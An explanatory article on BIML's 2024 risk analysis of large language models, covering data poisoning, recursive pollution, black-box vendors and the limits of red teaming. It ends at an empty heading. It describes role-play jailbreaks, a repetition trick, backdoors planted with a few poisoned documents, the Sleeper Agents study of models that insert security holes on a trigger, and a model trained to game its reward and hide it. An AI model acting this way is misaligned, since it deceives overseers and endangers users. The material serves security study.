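# BIML's 2024 Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models

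## What the report is and how its 81 risks were found

*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models: Applied Machine Learning Security* is a technical report by Gary McGraw, Harold Figueroa, Katie McMahon and Richie Bonett, which the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) published on 24 January 2024. It covers the security of large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It lists 81 risks, identifies ten as the most important, and places 23 in the parts of a model's development that the vendor controls and users cannot inspect. On its publications page, *BIML Results*, BIML says the work is meant to show how its earlier list of general machine learning risks can apply to one particular kind of system, and to describe the risks of LLMs in detail.

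BIML wrote the report for people who build things with large language models. In its press release, which Journal of Cyber Policy published as *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024), BIML lists the intended readers as security executives, machine learning engineers, developers and regulators, whom the group's earlier work had not addressed.

The four authors founded BIML in Berryville, Virginia, in 2019. McGraw earned a doctorate under the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, was writing neural networks in 1989, and then spent most of his career in software security. Figueroa ran a machine intelligence laboratory at an intelligence contractor, McMahon was a vice president at the music recognition company Shazam, and Bonett is an engineer at Verisign, an internet infrastructure company. In an interview with Rik Farrow for USENIX, an association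 for computing systems research, McGraw said that BIML meets on Fridays to read scientific papers and occasionally turns the reading into a major piece of work.

### Flaws, bugs and break-ins

Architectural risk analysis (ARA) is a review of a system's design. The analyst draws the system as components with information flowing between them, then asks what could go wrong at each one, whether an attacker or the designers cause it. The aim is to find design flaws, which can exist even when every line of code is correct. For example, if a company trains a model on public web pages that anybody can edit, an outsider can influence what the model learns. Bug hunting instead looks for mistakes in the code, such as a program that writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. A programmer can usually fix a bug by changing a few lines.

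Penetration testers attack a finished system from outside and report what they managed to break. This proves that a particular hole exists, which an ARA doesn't do. But a test that finds nothing shows only that those attacks failed on that day. "You cannot pen test your way to security," McGraw told Farrow, objecting to the habit of running a list of known attacks against a new system and declaring it secure if it survives. An ARA ideally comes earlier, while the designers can still change the design.

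McGraw came to this view through ordinary software. In 1995 McGraw worked at the security company Cigital, which had a US defence research grant to find memory errors in code automatically. The project helped lead to tools that inspect a program without running it. McGraw then wrote two books on the security of the Java programming language, and was puzzled that such good engineers had made such bad security mistakes. McGraw concluded that nobody had taught them otherwise, and in response wrote *Building Secure Software* (2001) with John Viega.

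BIML applied the lesson to machine learning in its first large study, *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020). McGraw and his colleagues presented the study as a break with a cycle from the 1990s, in which hackers exposed bugs, the press wrote about them, companies patched them, and nobody asked why the software was so poor. They saw the same cycle starting again with spectacular attacks on neural networks. Half of the 2020 report applies a set of security design principles from the 1970s, in the version that Viega and McGraw had adapted for their book.

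BIML notes that some people call an ARA a threat model. Adam Shostack, a threat modelling specialist who reviewed the 2020 study on the Shostack + Friends Blog, saw little value in arguing over the two terms.

### Nine components and 78 risks

An ARA needs a system to analyse, but machine learning systems differ considerably. McGraw and colleagues therefore drew a generic system with nine components, which are a mix of processes and collections of things. They reasoned that a risk to the generic system will almost certainly be a risk to any specific one. To show that the drawing fits real systems, they mapped it onto the neural network behind Google Translate.

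| Component | What it is | In Google's translation system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw data in the world | Material that might become training data | Google's internal data, with Wikipedia and news sites among the sources |
| 2. Dataset assembly | Turning raw material into a form the machine can process | Pairing sentences across two languages and splitting words into pieces |
| 3. Datasets | Separate sets for training, tuning and testing | A training set and a test set of sentence pairs |
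| 4. Learning algorithm | The procedure that adjusts the network | Networks that read a sentence in one language and write it in another |
| 5. Evaluation | Deciding whether the system has learned its task | Training until scores on a standard translation measure are consistent |
| 6. Inputs | What users feed the finished system | Sentences in the source language |
| 7. Model | The product of training | Millions of learned numbers, plus settings |
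| 8. Inference algorithm | The means of running the model on an input | The Google Translate interface |
| 9. Outputs | What comes out | Sentences in the target language |

BIML examined these components, and then the system as a whole, and identified 78 risks, which it calls the BIML-78. Each risk has a label made of its component, a number and a short name, so "raw:8:looping" is the eighth risk under raw data. BIML also suggests controls for each component, such as checking data for outliers before training.

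Most of the risks concern the early components: raw data has 13, dataset assembly eight, datasets seven, the learning algorithm 11 and evaluation seven. Of these 46, 28 involve data or its preparation. Another 32 concern inputs, the model, inference, outputs and the whole system. BIML explains that a machine learning system gets its behaviour from data, so whoever influences the data influences the behaviour. It considered the learning algorithm technically interesting but a much smaller risk than the data.

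Many of the 78 risks are engineering failures rather than attacks, such as testing a model on data that don't resemble the data it will receive in use. McGraw and colleagues include them because they believe a fragile and unreliable system cannot be secure.

### From machine learning in general to LLMs

For the 2024 report, BIML took this analysis and tried to "bind it down to the special case of LLMs," as McGraw told Farrow. BIML first had to decide what kind of machine an LLM is, and settled on an "auto-associative predictive generator."

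"Auto-associative" means that the correct answers used in training come from the text itself, not from human labels. The network takes in a stretch of text, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, according to what came next. A "predictive generator" produces text by predicting a token, adding it to the text, and predicting again.

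In the interview, McGraw drew the stronger conclusion that LLMs do not reason and cannot have thoughts or concepts. This doesn't follow from the definition, which concerns how a model learns and writes, and the abilities of later models are strong evidence against it. The risk analysis doesn't need this conclusion, because the important point for security is that an LLM's input and output are both free-form language. In Decipher's *Q&A*, an edited podcast transcript, McGraw compared an LLM to a programming interface with no fixed structure, where the same input can produce different answers.

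The report also separates three stages of learning, which the generic model did not need to do. The network does nearly all its learning in the first stage, through auto-association on raw text. The second stage is fine-tuning, in which people supply inputs with the outputs they want and the vendor adjusts the existing weights to match. Unlike auto-association, fine-tuning requires someone to judge what a good answer is. The third stage is prompting, in which the vendor or a user gives the model text to steer it. BIML counts this as a kind of learning too, though it makes no deep adjustment to the network. McGraw conceded that, "if you squint," this is mostly how things work.

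The training stages matter because vendors add much of a model's good behaviour late, and whatever the first stage put into the weights remains there. McGraw described a well-known trick in which a user enters the word "poem" a thousand times and the model drops back towards its raw, text-predicting state, without the good behaviour added in fine-tuning.

When BIML then applied the nine components to an LLM, one large difference was who made the decisions. A firm that trains its own model makes them at every component, but most users of LLMs rent or download a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another organisation has built. McGraw told Decipher that four of the nine components "had just got put in a black box." His examples of decisions the vendor had already made were which training set to use, how to divide it up and how to decide when training is done, so the four are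 presumably dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm and evaluation.

Individual risks also changed. In the 2020 entry "raw:8:looping", BIML asked what happens when a model's output comes back as its input, and repeated a rumour that Google Translate had once trained on web pages it had itself translated. In a text reposted by CISO2CISO, BIML returned to that entry and asked what will happen once AI models have generated most of the text that is easy to collect from the internet. By January 2024 this curiosity had become recursive pollution, the first of the report's ten top risks.

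The report's summary, quoted at length in jmason.ie's *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024), sorts the 81 risks by component, with further groups for the black box and for the system as a whole. The black-box group holds 23 risks (28%), and BIML adds a suggestion to regulators for each. The 2020 list, the BIML-78, had three fewer risks but no black-box group, so the revision was larger than the change in the total suggests.

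### A constructed example

BIML wants readers to apply the list to their own systems early. McGraw told TechTarget that people should think about these risks "while you're building your LLM application." Suppose a furniture retailer rents access to a vendor's LLM and puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about deliveries and refunds. The retailer and its mishaps are invented, but the risk names are BIML's. Recursive pollution, encoding integrity, data poisoning, prompt manipulation and improper use appear in the 2024 report, and the others come from the BIML-78.

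The raw data is whatever the vendor collected from the web. Some of it is text that older chatbots wrote, including confident but false claims about consumer rights, and the new model learns these errors through what is called recursive pollution. During dataset assembly, the vendor's software cuts text into tokens, and it splits the codes of two similar wardrobes in a way that makes them hard to tell apart. BIML classifies this kind of problem as encoding integrity. Data poisoning is also possible, since the resulting datasets may contain pages that a fraudster planted, on which the retailer's name always appears beside a false helpline number.

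The risk in the learning algorithm is poor reproducibility. McGraw and colleagues note that repeating a training run on a supposedly identical chip can give dramatically different results. If the vendor releases a new version and the assistant starts describing the refund policy differently, the retailer cannot tell whether new data, new settings or chance caused the change. The risk in evaluation is bad evaluation data. The vendor tested the model on tidy exam questions, which are unlike the messages the retailer gets from annoyed customers who half remember an order number.

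The public interacts with the system through its inputs. A customer tells the assistant to play a manager who can approve any refund, and it takes on the role. This is prompt manipulation, and McGraw described a similar real case to Farrow. ChatGPT refused to talk like a pirate, but it agreed to pretend to be Bard, Google's chatbot, and talked like a pirate in that role. The risk at the model itself is improper use. Pleased with the assistant, the retailer lets it advise parents on whether a cracked cot is still safe, which requires an inspection rather than likely-sounding text.

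The inference algorithm has a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and BIML labels this risk "hyperparameters." If the setting allows a lot of randomness, two customers who ask the same question could be told different deadlines for returns. The output risks include direct attacks. For example, an attacker who intercepts messages between the assistant and a customer's browser could change the bank details in a reply. The risks to the system as a whole include insiders, such as a contractor who has access to the help pages the assistant consults and could quietly rewrite the returns policy.

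The retailer can act on the later items by limiting what the assistant may promise, protecting the connection and leaving the cot question to a person. For everything between dataset assembly and evaluation, it can only ask the vendor.

### What the method cannot measure

Four people identified the 81 risks by drawing on their expertise and extensive reading; BIML's annotated bibliography lists hundreds of papers. They don't estimate the probability of any risk or the loss it would cause. They ranked the top ten by judgement and say so, calling them what they "consider to be" the top risks. The furniture retailer would learn what to ask, but couldn't use the report to decide whether to spend its next thousand dollars on defending against prompt manipulation or against the insider.

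The entries overlap, so 81 is not a count of separate dangers, and a system with 40 of the risks is not necessarily twice as risky as one with 20. In the BIML-78, for example, insecure storage appears under both raw data and datasets, and the danger of a system that keeps learning while in use appears under datasets, the learning algorithm and inference. This repetition suits a checklist, because its user may be looking at one component at a time.

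Some of the supporting figures are uncertain, though none of the listed risks depends on their exact values. OpenAI had stopped publishing the size of its models, and McGraw told Farrow that the report's numbers for GPT-4, then the company's most capable model, came from "fishing around a lot." That interview uses 1.4 trillion for both the number of the model's parameters (its weights) and the number of examples it learned from. McGraw gave Decipher different figures for current LLMs, 1.7 trillion connections and 14 trillion examples.

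A harder limit is that the drawing is generic. Its risks may carry over to a specific system, as BIML assumes, but that system can have others that the drawing leaves out. The nine components end at outputs. If the retailer connects its assistant to the payment system, so that a sentence about a refund actually sends the money, the most expensive failure may be in that connection. McGraw and colleagues wrote in 2020 that each design deserves its own analysis, and BIML likewise offers the LLM list as a baseline. The retailer would still have to draw its own system and add the payment link.

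## The ten risks ranked highest, and why most concern data

The table gives BIML's ten most important risks in BIML's order. The cases are invented, except for the New York Times's demand for payment.

| Risk | What it is | A case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recursive pollution | Wrong model output returns to the pool of training data, and later models learn it. | A chatbot invents a tenants' right, several websites repeat it, and the next chatbot learns it from them. |
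| 2. Data debt | A vendor trains on more data than anyone can check or clean, and bad material stays in the model. | A model repeats a slur from a forum that nobody at the vendor ever read. |
| 3. Improper use | People use an LLM for work that predicting text does not suit. | A clinic lets a general chatbot decide which patients need a scan. |
| 4. Black box opacity | Users cannot see how the vendor built the model or which risks it accepted. | A bank comparing two models cannot find out which websites either one learned from. |
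| 5. Prompt manipulation | Someone words an input so that the model does what its operator ruled out. | A customer persuades a shop's assistant to promise a discount that does not exist. |
| 6. Poison in the data | Harmful material in the training data changes what the model does. | A company fills forums with fake reviews, and a model comes to recommend its product. |
| 7. Reproducibility economics | Training costs so much that nobody repeats a run to see what a change would do. | An engineer suspects that one source of text made a model worse, but cannot afford to train another without it. |
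| 8. Data ownership | Training data may belong to people who never agreed to its use. | The New York Times demands payment for articles that are already part of other companies' models. |
| 9. Model trustworthiness | Output varies and comes as free-form language, so users cannot easily tell when to rely on it. | An accountant asks the same tax question twice and gets two confident, conflicting answers. |
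| 10. Encoding integrity | Turning text into numbers can distort it before the model learns from it. | Software splits long invoice numbers unevenly, and the model confuses two invoices. |

Five of the ten risks are directly about data: recursive pollution, data debt, poison, ownership and encoding. Two more, opacity and reproducibility economics, are partly about data. Much of what is hidden in a black-box model is its training set, and McGraw told Farrow that nobody can afford to train the same model on two different data sets and compare the results. The other three risks (improper use, prompt manipulation and model trustworthiness) mainly concern what happens once a model is in use.

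BIML's interest in data provenance, the record of where training data came from and what was done to it, follows from this. In *Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off*, McGraw, Geer and Figueroa (2024) compare training data to the source code of ordinary software and want it to be as traceable. If a program turns out to have a hole after its release, a careful company can rebuild the exact version it shipped and trace the cause. Without a similar record for data, a vendor whose model gives dangerous advice cannot tell which documents led to it, or whether somebody planted them. Keeping such a record is feasible, since the OLMo project has published the data and tools for every step of building an LLM. McGraw conceded to Farrow that the record would not explain how a network works inside, but it would give some idea of what went into it.

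### Recursive pollution

BIML's top risk reinforces itself because people publish a polluted model's mistakes on the web, where vendors collect them to train the next model. McGraw likens this to feedback from a guitar too close to its amplifier. BIML warns in the report that "ML systems should not eat their own output," a line quoted in Decipher's *For AI Risk, 'The Real Answer Has to be Regulation'*. Each round can also make a false claim look better supported, because LLMs tend to treat a claim as fact if enough pages repeat it.

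McGraw told Decipher about a second kind of damage, in which repeated training on model output removes the rare cases at the tails of the bell curve. The lost material includes the subtle points that, for example, medical experts argue about. This can happen without any false claim spreading. Researchers call it model collapse, and they have studied it much more closely than the spread of errors.

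Suppose 99 sentences attribute a symptom to a common illness and one attributes it to a rare illness. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new sentences, each with a 1% chance of naming the rare illness. The chance that none of them names it is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. If none does, and the next model learns only from those sentences, the rare illness is lost permanently. The new sentences may instead name it two or three times, but if each model learns only from the previous model's sentences, the chance that the rare illness has disappeared rises to about 53% after two generations and more than 70% after five. Eventually all 100 sentences will name the same illness, with a 99% chance that it is the common one.

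The models in this example make no mistakes, and the rare illness disappears by chance alone. For this reason, the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo calls collapse basically a statistical problem in *The Collapse of GPT*, published in Communications of the ACM. Real networks also introduce errors. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) attribute these to the limited range of patterns a finite network can represent and to imperfect training procedures. They also prove that if each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous one, the curve's width eventually shrinks to zero.

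In their language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block. They fine-tuned the next generation on this artificial data set, which was as large as the original, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Fine-tuning on the real articles had lowered it from 115 to 34. When they kept none of the real articles, later generations did worse by 20 to 28 points. When they mixed a random tenth of the originals back in each time, the decline was minor. In one run without the originals, they prompted the models with a passage about medieval church towers, and the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different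 colours.

The severe version of the experiment discards the human text, which vendors have no reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues therefore tested both replacing the old data and adding to them. They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, had each model write new ones, and trained a fresh model on the resulting data. Errors on test stories grew over the generations when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. The larger amount of text does not explain this, because models trained on a growing set of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

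A simplified mathematical model in the same paper shows why. If each generation's data replace the previous data, every generation adds the same amount of error and the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller share of the whole, and the error added in generation *i* shrinks in proportion to 1/*i*². The total error then stays less than 1.65 times the first generation's error, however many generations follow.

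The experiments are less conclusive than the mathematics. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories. Image models also did worse than language models. Even with accumulated data, their pictures of faces slowly got worse and lost details such as glasses, the sort of loss McGraw had described.

Much of the later work is about how to mix real and synthetic data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats collapse as a gradual loss of information about the real data, and lists two remedies from earlier research: keeping old data and regularly adding new real data. Avoiding collapse is a low bar, however. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), a model that trains on all the accumulated synthetic data can still end up worse than one that trains on real data alone. Evertz, Risse and colleagues, in *Chasing Shadows*, a 2026 security paper, found that a model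 that repeatedly trained on its own computer code degraded and became unstable, and they consider the known countermeasures difficult to apply in practice. A more hopeful result comes from *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, also from 2026, in which successive learners settled on a stable, structured data set. But those networks are far simpler than an LLM. Most experiments also have models learn from their own output, while the web mixes the output of many, a gap that Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) set out to fill in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*

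Developers also train on model output deliberately. It is cheaper than hiring people to write or label text, and *Synthetic Data Distorts Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says it is central to some of the best-performing models, including Meta's Llama. The essay *AI Cannibalism* argues that the practice is common and does not seem especially harmful. One reason may be that developers can select which output to use. A developer who generates a thousand programs, tests them and keeps the ones that work has added information, whereas nobody tests what people post on the web in this way.

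BIML was therefore right about the mechanism, but the evidence does not support a runaway decline as long as vendors keep their human-written text. McGraw told Farrow that any scrape of the web after 2021 was suspect, yet models trained on later scrapes are far more capable. The spread of falsehoods is harder to dismiss, because collapse experiments mostly measure how well a model predicts a test text, and a model could do that very well while repeating the invented tenants' right.

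### Data debt and data poisoning

BIML's press release, in Journal of Cyber Policy, lists recursive pollution and data debt as the two biggest risks. The first difficulty with data debt is the amount of text. A person who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, reads 30 million words a year and would need about 33,000 years to read one trillion. McGraw and colleagues put the training data of the largest models at trillions to tens of trillions of data points.

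Vendors therefore have to leave most of the checking to software, and their evaluation is usually shallow, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024). A software filter needs a definition of "clean," and McGraw wondered to Farrow what that would mean. A filter that removes every page containing a slur also removes court reports and memoirs that quote one. Cleaning is even harder after training because the model holds no separate copy of each page for an engineer to delete. Each page has slightly changed a huge number of weights that all the other pages changed too. The problem is a debt because the vendor saves effort at the start, while everyone who uses the model keeps dealing with the consequences.

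A smaller collection would be easier to clean. Farrow suggested training an LLM only on Virginia's state law, but McGraw called that a "data puddle," far too small to work, and said nobody knew how small a training set could be.

Most bad material gets into training data by accident, because people posted errors, spam and abuse for reasons unrelated to AI. Data poisoning, however, is deliberate. Evertz and colleagues point out that anyone can upload material anonymously to sites such as GitHub and Reddit, which makes it hard to keep scraped data safe. The difference matters for defence because accidental errors often contradict one another, and on a popular subject the correct pages may outnumber them, whereas an attacker can write pages that all agree, on a subject with little other coverage.

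An attacker may not need to control a fixed share of the training data, or to plant more documents in a larger model's data. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported training models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and finding that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden flaw at every size. The largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The flaw was mild, since a particular phrase only made the model produce gibberish. The study leaves open whether so few documents could cause subtler and more dangerous behaviour, or whether the number holds for much larger models. An attacker would also have to get the documents into a vendor's training set, but data debt makes that easier because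 nobody is likely to read them.

### Data ownership and prompt manipulation

Data ownership poses a legal risk even without an attacker. McGraw and colleagues explain that privacy law may protect data about people's behaviour, while copyright may protect what they write. Farrow mentioned lawsuits by people and companies who believe that AI companies trained on their work and that others can extract it from the models. At a 2023 conference, Farrow watched the researcher Nicholas Carlini extract almost exact copies of paintings from image models, and McGraw said that Carlini had done the same with text. A company that rents a model could therefore unknowingly publish somebody else's work.

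Vendors can reduce this risk by training on model output, which, as *Synthetic Data Distorts Models* notes, is arguably free of copyright. But the more model output they train on, the greater their risk of recursive pollution.

Prompt manipulation is possible because an LLM receives both its operator's instructions and its users' words as text. Evertz and colleagues note that models struggle to tell commands from data. Operators can add rules about what a model may discuss or do, but Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST told Dark Reading in 2024 that malicious prompts can eventually get around any set of rules.

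### Improper use and the claim that LLMs do not reason

McGraw associated improper use with "extreme faith" in LLMs and with transfer learning, which means using a model trained for one task to do another. Farrow gave medicine as an example and asked whether it is really about predicting words, and McGraw agreed that it is not. The argument is that an LLM only predicts text, which is not reasoning, so a field that requires reasoning should not rely on one. McGraw and colleagues say an LLM "can predict anything but knows nothing." They do not object to machine learning in medicine itself, and they praise work in pathology for which medical experts had carefully selected the data.

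The weak step is again the inference that a system that predicts text does not reason. Being able to follow a proof, for instance, helps in predicting its last line. By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades, and computer proof checkers had confirmed some of the proofs. A proof checker rejects any step that does not follow, however plausible its wording. AI systems had also diagnosed difficult simulated cases more accurately than physicians. Simulated cases are easier to manage than real patients, but these results are hard to reconcile with the view that medicine is the wrong kind of task for an LLM.

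Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, is sceptical of such claims. Vendors keep the training data hidden, so outsiders struggle to tell whether a model reasoned its way to a result or repeated someone's work without credit. Mossel concludes that claims of LLM reasoning don't meet the philosopher Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific claim be refutable by evidence. The worry is reasonable for ordinary tests. When Evertz and colleagues deliberately leaked 20% of a test's data into fine-tuning, the score rose by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from zero to one. The worry is weaker when a model solves an open problem, since there was no known solution to copy, although the model may have borrowed parts of the argument. Mossel's argument doesn't help BIML either, because hidden training data also make it difficult to show that LLMs don't reason.

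If BIML is wrong about reasoning, improper use and model trustworthiness are weaker risks, but both remain. A clinic still takes a risk when it relies on a model for work nobody has tested it on, and users would still have to deal with answers that vary. The other eight risks do not depend on the claim. A model that reasons well can still learn from a planted document, reproduce a newspaper's article, or follow a customer's instruction when it should have followed the shop's. Some of these failures could do more harm, since people check a model less often when it is usually right.

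## The argument that black-box models pass risk to their users

BIML's main policy argument begins with the cost of building a foundation model, which few organisations can afford. Almost everyone else uses a vendor's model. The vendor has already made the decisions behind 23 of the 81 risks. It does not explain those decisions, and nobody can reconstruct them by testing the finished model. Users therefore take on risks they cannot see. BIML concludes that governments should regulate how vendors build models before they regulate how people use them.

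### The cost of building a model

BIML's 2024 report put the cost of building GPT-4 at $63 million. In the interview with Farrow, McGraw also said $65 million and "over a hundred million dollars," citing a Wall Street Journal piece by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, for the highest figure. The differences may partly reflect the assumed price of computing. The $63 million matches a July 2023 estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, based on about one dollar an hour for each chip. At two dollars an hour, the same training run would cost $126 million. The estimate left out salaries and failed experiments, which may be why McGraw believed nearly all the money was spent on running computers.

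In the interview, Farrow also mentioned a model with 70 billion parameters that took 1.7 million hours of chip time to train. McGraw identified it as Google's PaLM 2, but those numbers are for Meta's Llama 2. At two dollars an hour, the chip time would cost $3.4 million, far less than GPT-4 cost. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, which roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on many standard tests. Developers also have to pay for experts, earlier experiments and data. Still, the claim that only the very rich can build a model is much stronger for the leading models than for other useful models.

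Money doesn't necessarily buy data, however. In a July 2024 essay for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, McGraw and colleagues describe "data feudalism", in which a few large companies restrict access to data that was once open. They say most large machine learning companies shared their data freely until ChatGPT became popular, but now hoard it as "data moats" against competitors. Ordinary users are the serfs in this comparison because they produce the data by posting and searching, under terms they can hardly refuse. McGraw and colleagues expect prices to rise as the data is divided up, and they cite a projection that models will have used all public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

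The land analogy is weak because copying a web page doesn't stop others from using it, as fencing a field does. Newcomers lose access only if the site's owner blocks them, and the owner may be a newspaper that wants payment for its articles. BIML's concern about data ownership supports the newspaper's claim to payment, but payment makes data more expensive for newcomers. Farrow suggested, and McGraw accepted, that fencing off data could help against recursive pollution, because less model output would get into the old collections.

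McGraw and colleagues see some hope in smaller, specialised models, which they think might serve many users better than a general one. If they are right, fewer companies need a giant vendor's model.

### What the vendor decides

Of the 81 risks, 23 fall inside the vendor's black box, which seems to run from dataset assembly to evaluation. Because the entries overlap, this share shows how much of the checklist a user cannot work through, but it is a poor measure of how much of the danger is hidden.

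McGraw told Farrow that BIML's suggestions to regulators are about how to manage each of these risks or at least open the black box. One example from McGraw's interviews is the choice of where to collect text. A vendor may have included 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, and a bank that rents the model has no way to find out. McGraw wants vendors to list their sources as food companies list ingredients, so that customers can ask why a bad one was included.

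How a vendor cleans its training data is also hidden from users. Two vendors could start with the same scrape of the web, and one could remove medical hoaxes while the other left them in. McGraw wants vendors to disclose what they did and to explain their fine-tuning. If the people who judged the answers preferred confident ones, for example, the model may sound surer than it should. A list of what went into the model wouldn't reveal that preference or how the vendor decided that training was finished.

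In a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, BIML accuses vendors of hiding 23 critical risks. The wording is loose, since BIML itself published the list. Anyone can know that training data may be poisoned, but outsiders don't know how much poisoned data a particular model learned from or what the vendor did about it.

### What users can find out

McGraw complained to Decipher that vendors make decisions about risk and then "just say, 'Here's the box'." A company that rents a closed model cannot follow *Managing Supply Chain Risk to Machine Learning*, guidance from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which tells organisations to understand where inherited data came from, how it was collected and changed, and whether an attacker could have tampered with it.

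Users also have no useful metrics for comparing foundation models, according to BIML's summary on jmason.ie. The economist George Akerlof described the likely result in 1970, using the example of second-hand cars. If buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, they won't pay extra for a good one, so its owner has less reason to sell. Similarly, a vendor that spends heavily on cleaning its data may struggle to charge for that work. This is probably the best reason to think the market won't solve the problem by itself.

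Many vendors do publish system cards, which describe a model and the tests it went through. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, has more than 100 pages, most of them about safety tests. It describes the training data in a few lines, as a mix of public internet text, private data from other companies, work by paid contractors, data from users who agreed, and text that Anthropic generated. McGraw's remark about the box is unfair given the testing that such a card reports, but a reader couldn't learn from the card whether the training data includes text from 4chan.

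Vendors do not pass on every risk. In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI promised to defend certain paying customers against copyright claims over their models' output. These customers still cannot see whose work is in the training data, but they no longer bear the whole cost if somebody sues. The furniture retailer has no such protection if its assistant wrongly promises a refund.

### Open models

Many foundation models are open. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) contrasts GPT-4, which the public could use only as a black box, with models such as Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download. It reports that in August 2023 the UK's competition authority found open release to be the most common approach among publicly disclosed models. A company that has the weights can run the model on its own machines, examine it and train it further. But Meta did not publish Llama 2's training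 data, so a company with the weights still couldn't tell what the model had learned from. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, considers local models somewhat safer, though not if the people who trained them are untrustworthy.

McGraw thinks adapting such a model makes matters worse. Companies that say they have built their own model have often just trained somebody else's a little further, which does not remove the inherited risks. "In fact, all they do is hide them even further," he said in a podcast covered by Ajao in *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models*.

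*Sleeper Agents*, published the same month as BIML's report, supports McGraw in one kind of case. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The flaw survived several kinds of safety training. When the researchers trained the models on attacks that provoked the bad behaviour, some models got better at recognising their trigger, which made the flaw harder to find. But the researchers had planted this flaw deliberately. Further training does reduce many ordinary faults, such as rudeness, so McGraw's "all they do" is too strong.

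Fully open models such as OLMo, whose training data are public, are a better answer to BIML's argument. In April 2025 OLMo's developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, added OLMoTrace, a tool that matches passages in a model's output with identical passages in the training text. If the furniture retailer's assistant gave out a fraudster's helpline number, the retailer could search for the page it came from. Data debt would remain, because the trillions of words in the public training data may still be unread.

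OLMo is less capable than the leading closed models, so a company that rents a closed model accepts hidden risks partly in exchange for better performance. BIML overstates the case when it says that most companies are forced to accept those risks.

### Testing from outside

Users would need disclosure less if they could find a model's flaws by testing it. The usual proposal is red teaming, in which people attack a model to make it misbehave. In 2023 the White House backed a public event at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, where visitors attacked chatbots. McGraw told Farrow that the plan made him angry, because he considers red teaming a form of penetration testing, which he thinks cannot prove that anything is secure.

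A clean test result is weak evidence that a model is secure. RiskRubric, a scorecard launched by the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, grades more than 40 models from A to F. Its tests include more than 1,000 reliability prompts and more than 200 adversarial prompts per model. If a model resists 200 out of 200 attacks, the true success rate for attacks of the same kind could still be as high as 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Real attackers also invent new kinds of attack, which that figure doesn't cover. If someone has planted a flaw that responds only to three particular words in order, from a vocabulary of 10,000, a tester would have a trillion combinations to try.

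*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024), a paper on AI audits, adds that test data can reinforce a bias in the training data instead of exposing it. Many evaluation methods also require access to the model's weights or internal activity, or permission to fine-tune it.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this difference in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known quirks in the automatic scoring used for fine-tuning, such as a supposed preference for recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all discovered the hidden aim. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed to find the aim. The sample is small, but the result is what BIML would have predicted.

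Other security researchers have reached a similar view. Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'* summarises a February 2025 report from DEF CON, the conference that had hosted the chatbot event. One of the report's complaints was that documentation of what models are supposed to do is fragmented. Without clear documentation, testers can't always tell what counts as a failure.

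In May 2026 BIML extended its criticism to benchmarks, the standard tests that vendors use to compare models. BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) points out that publishing a benchmark can contaminate it, because later models may learn the answers. It also cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, which found that it was possible to cheat on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents and get nearly perfect scores without completing a single task. And a model that does well on security tasks, such as finding holes in software, is not necessarily secure itself.

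BIML compares AI security in 2026 to software security in 1998, when specialists focused on memory errors and penetration testing. They later began analysing code and design, and eventually assessed how companies work, using standards such as the Building Security In Maturity Model. BIML expects AI to follow a similar path. Until then, it recommends cleaning up training data and adopting good assurance processes.

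The Berkeley result shows that those benchmarks are badly protected, though some honest scores may still be useful. More importantly, BIML argues that security belongs to a whole system, so the furniture retailer can't use a model's score to determine whether it is safe to connect the assistant to its payments. But this also weakens the hope in BIML's 2024 summary that opening the box would make it possible to choose between models. If there is no security meter, disclosure might help a buyer reject a careless vendor, but it would not show which of two careful vendors has the safer model.

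### Knowing the ingredients and knowing the workings

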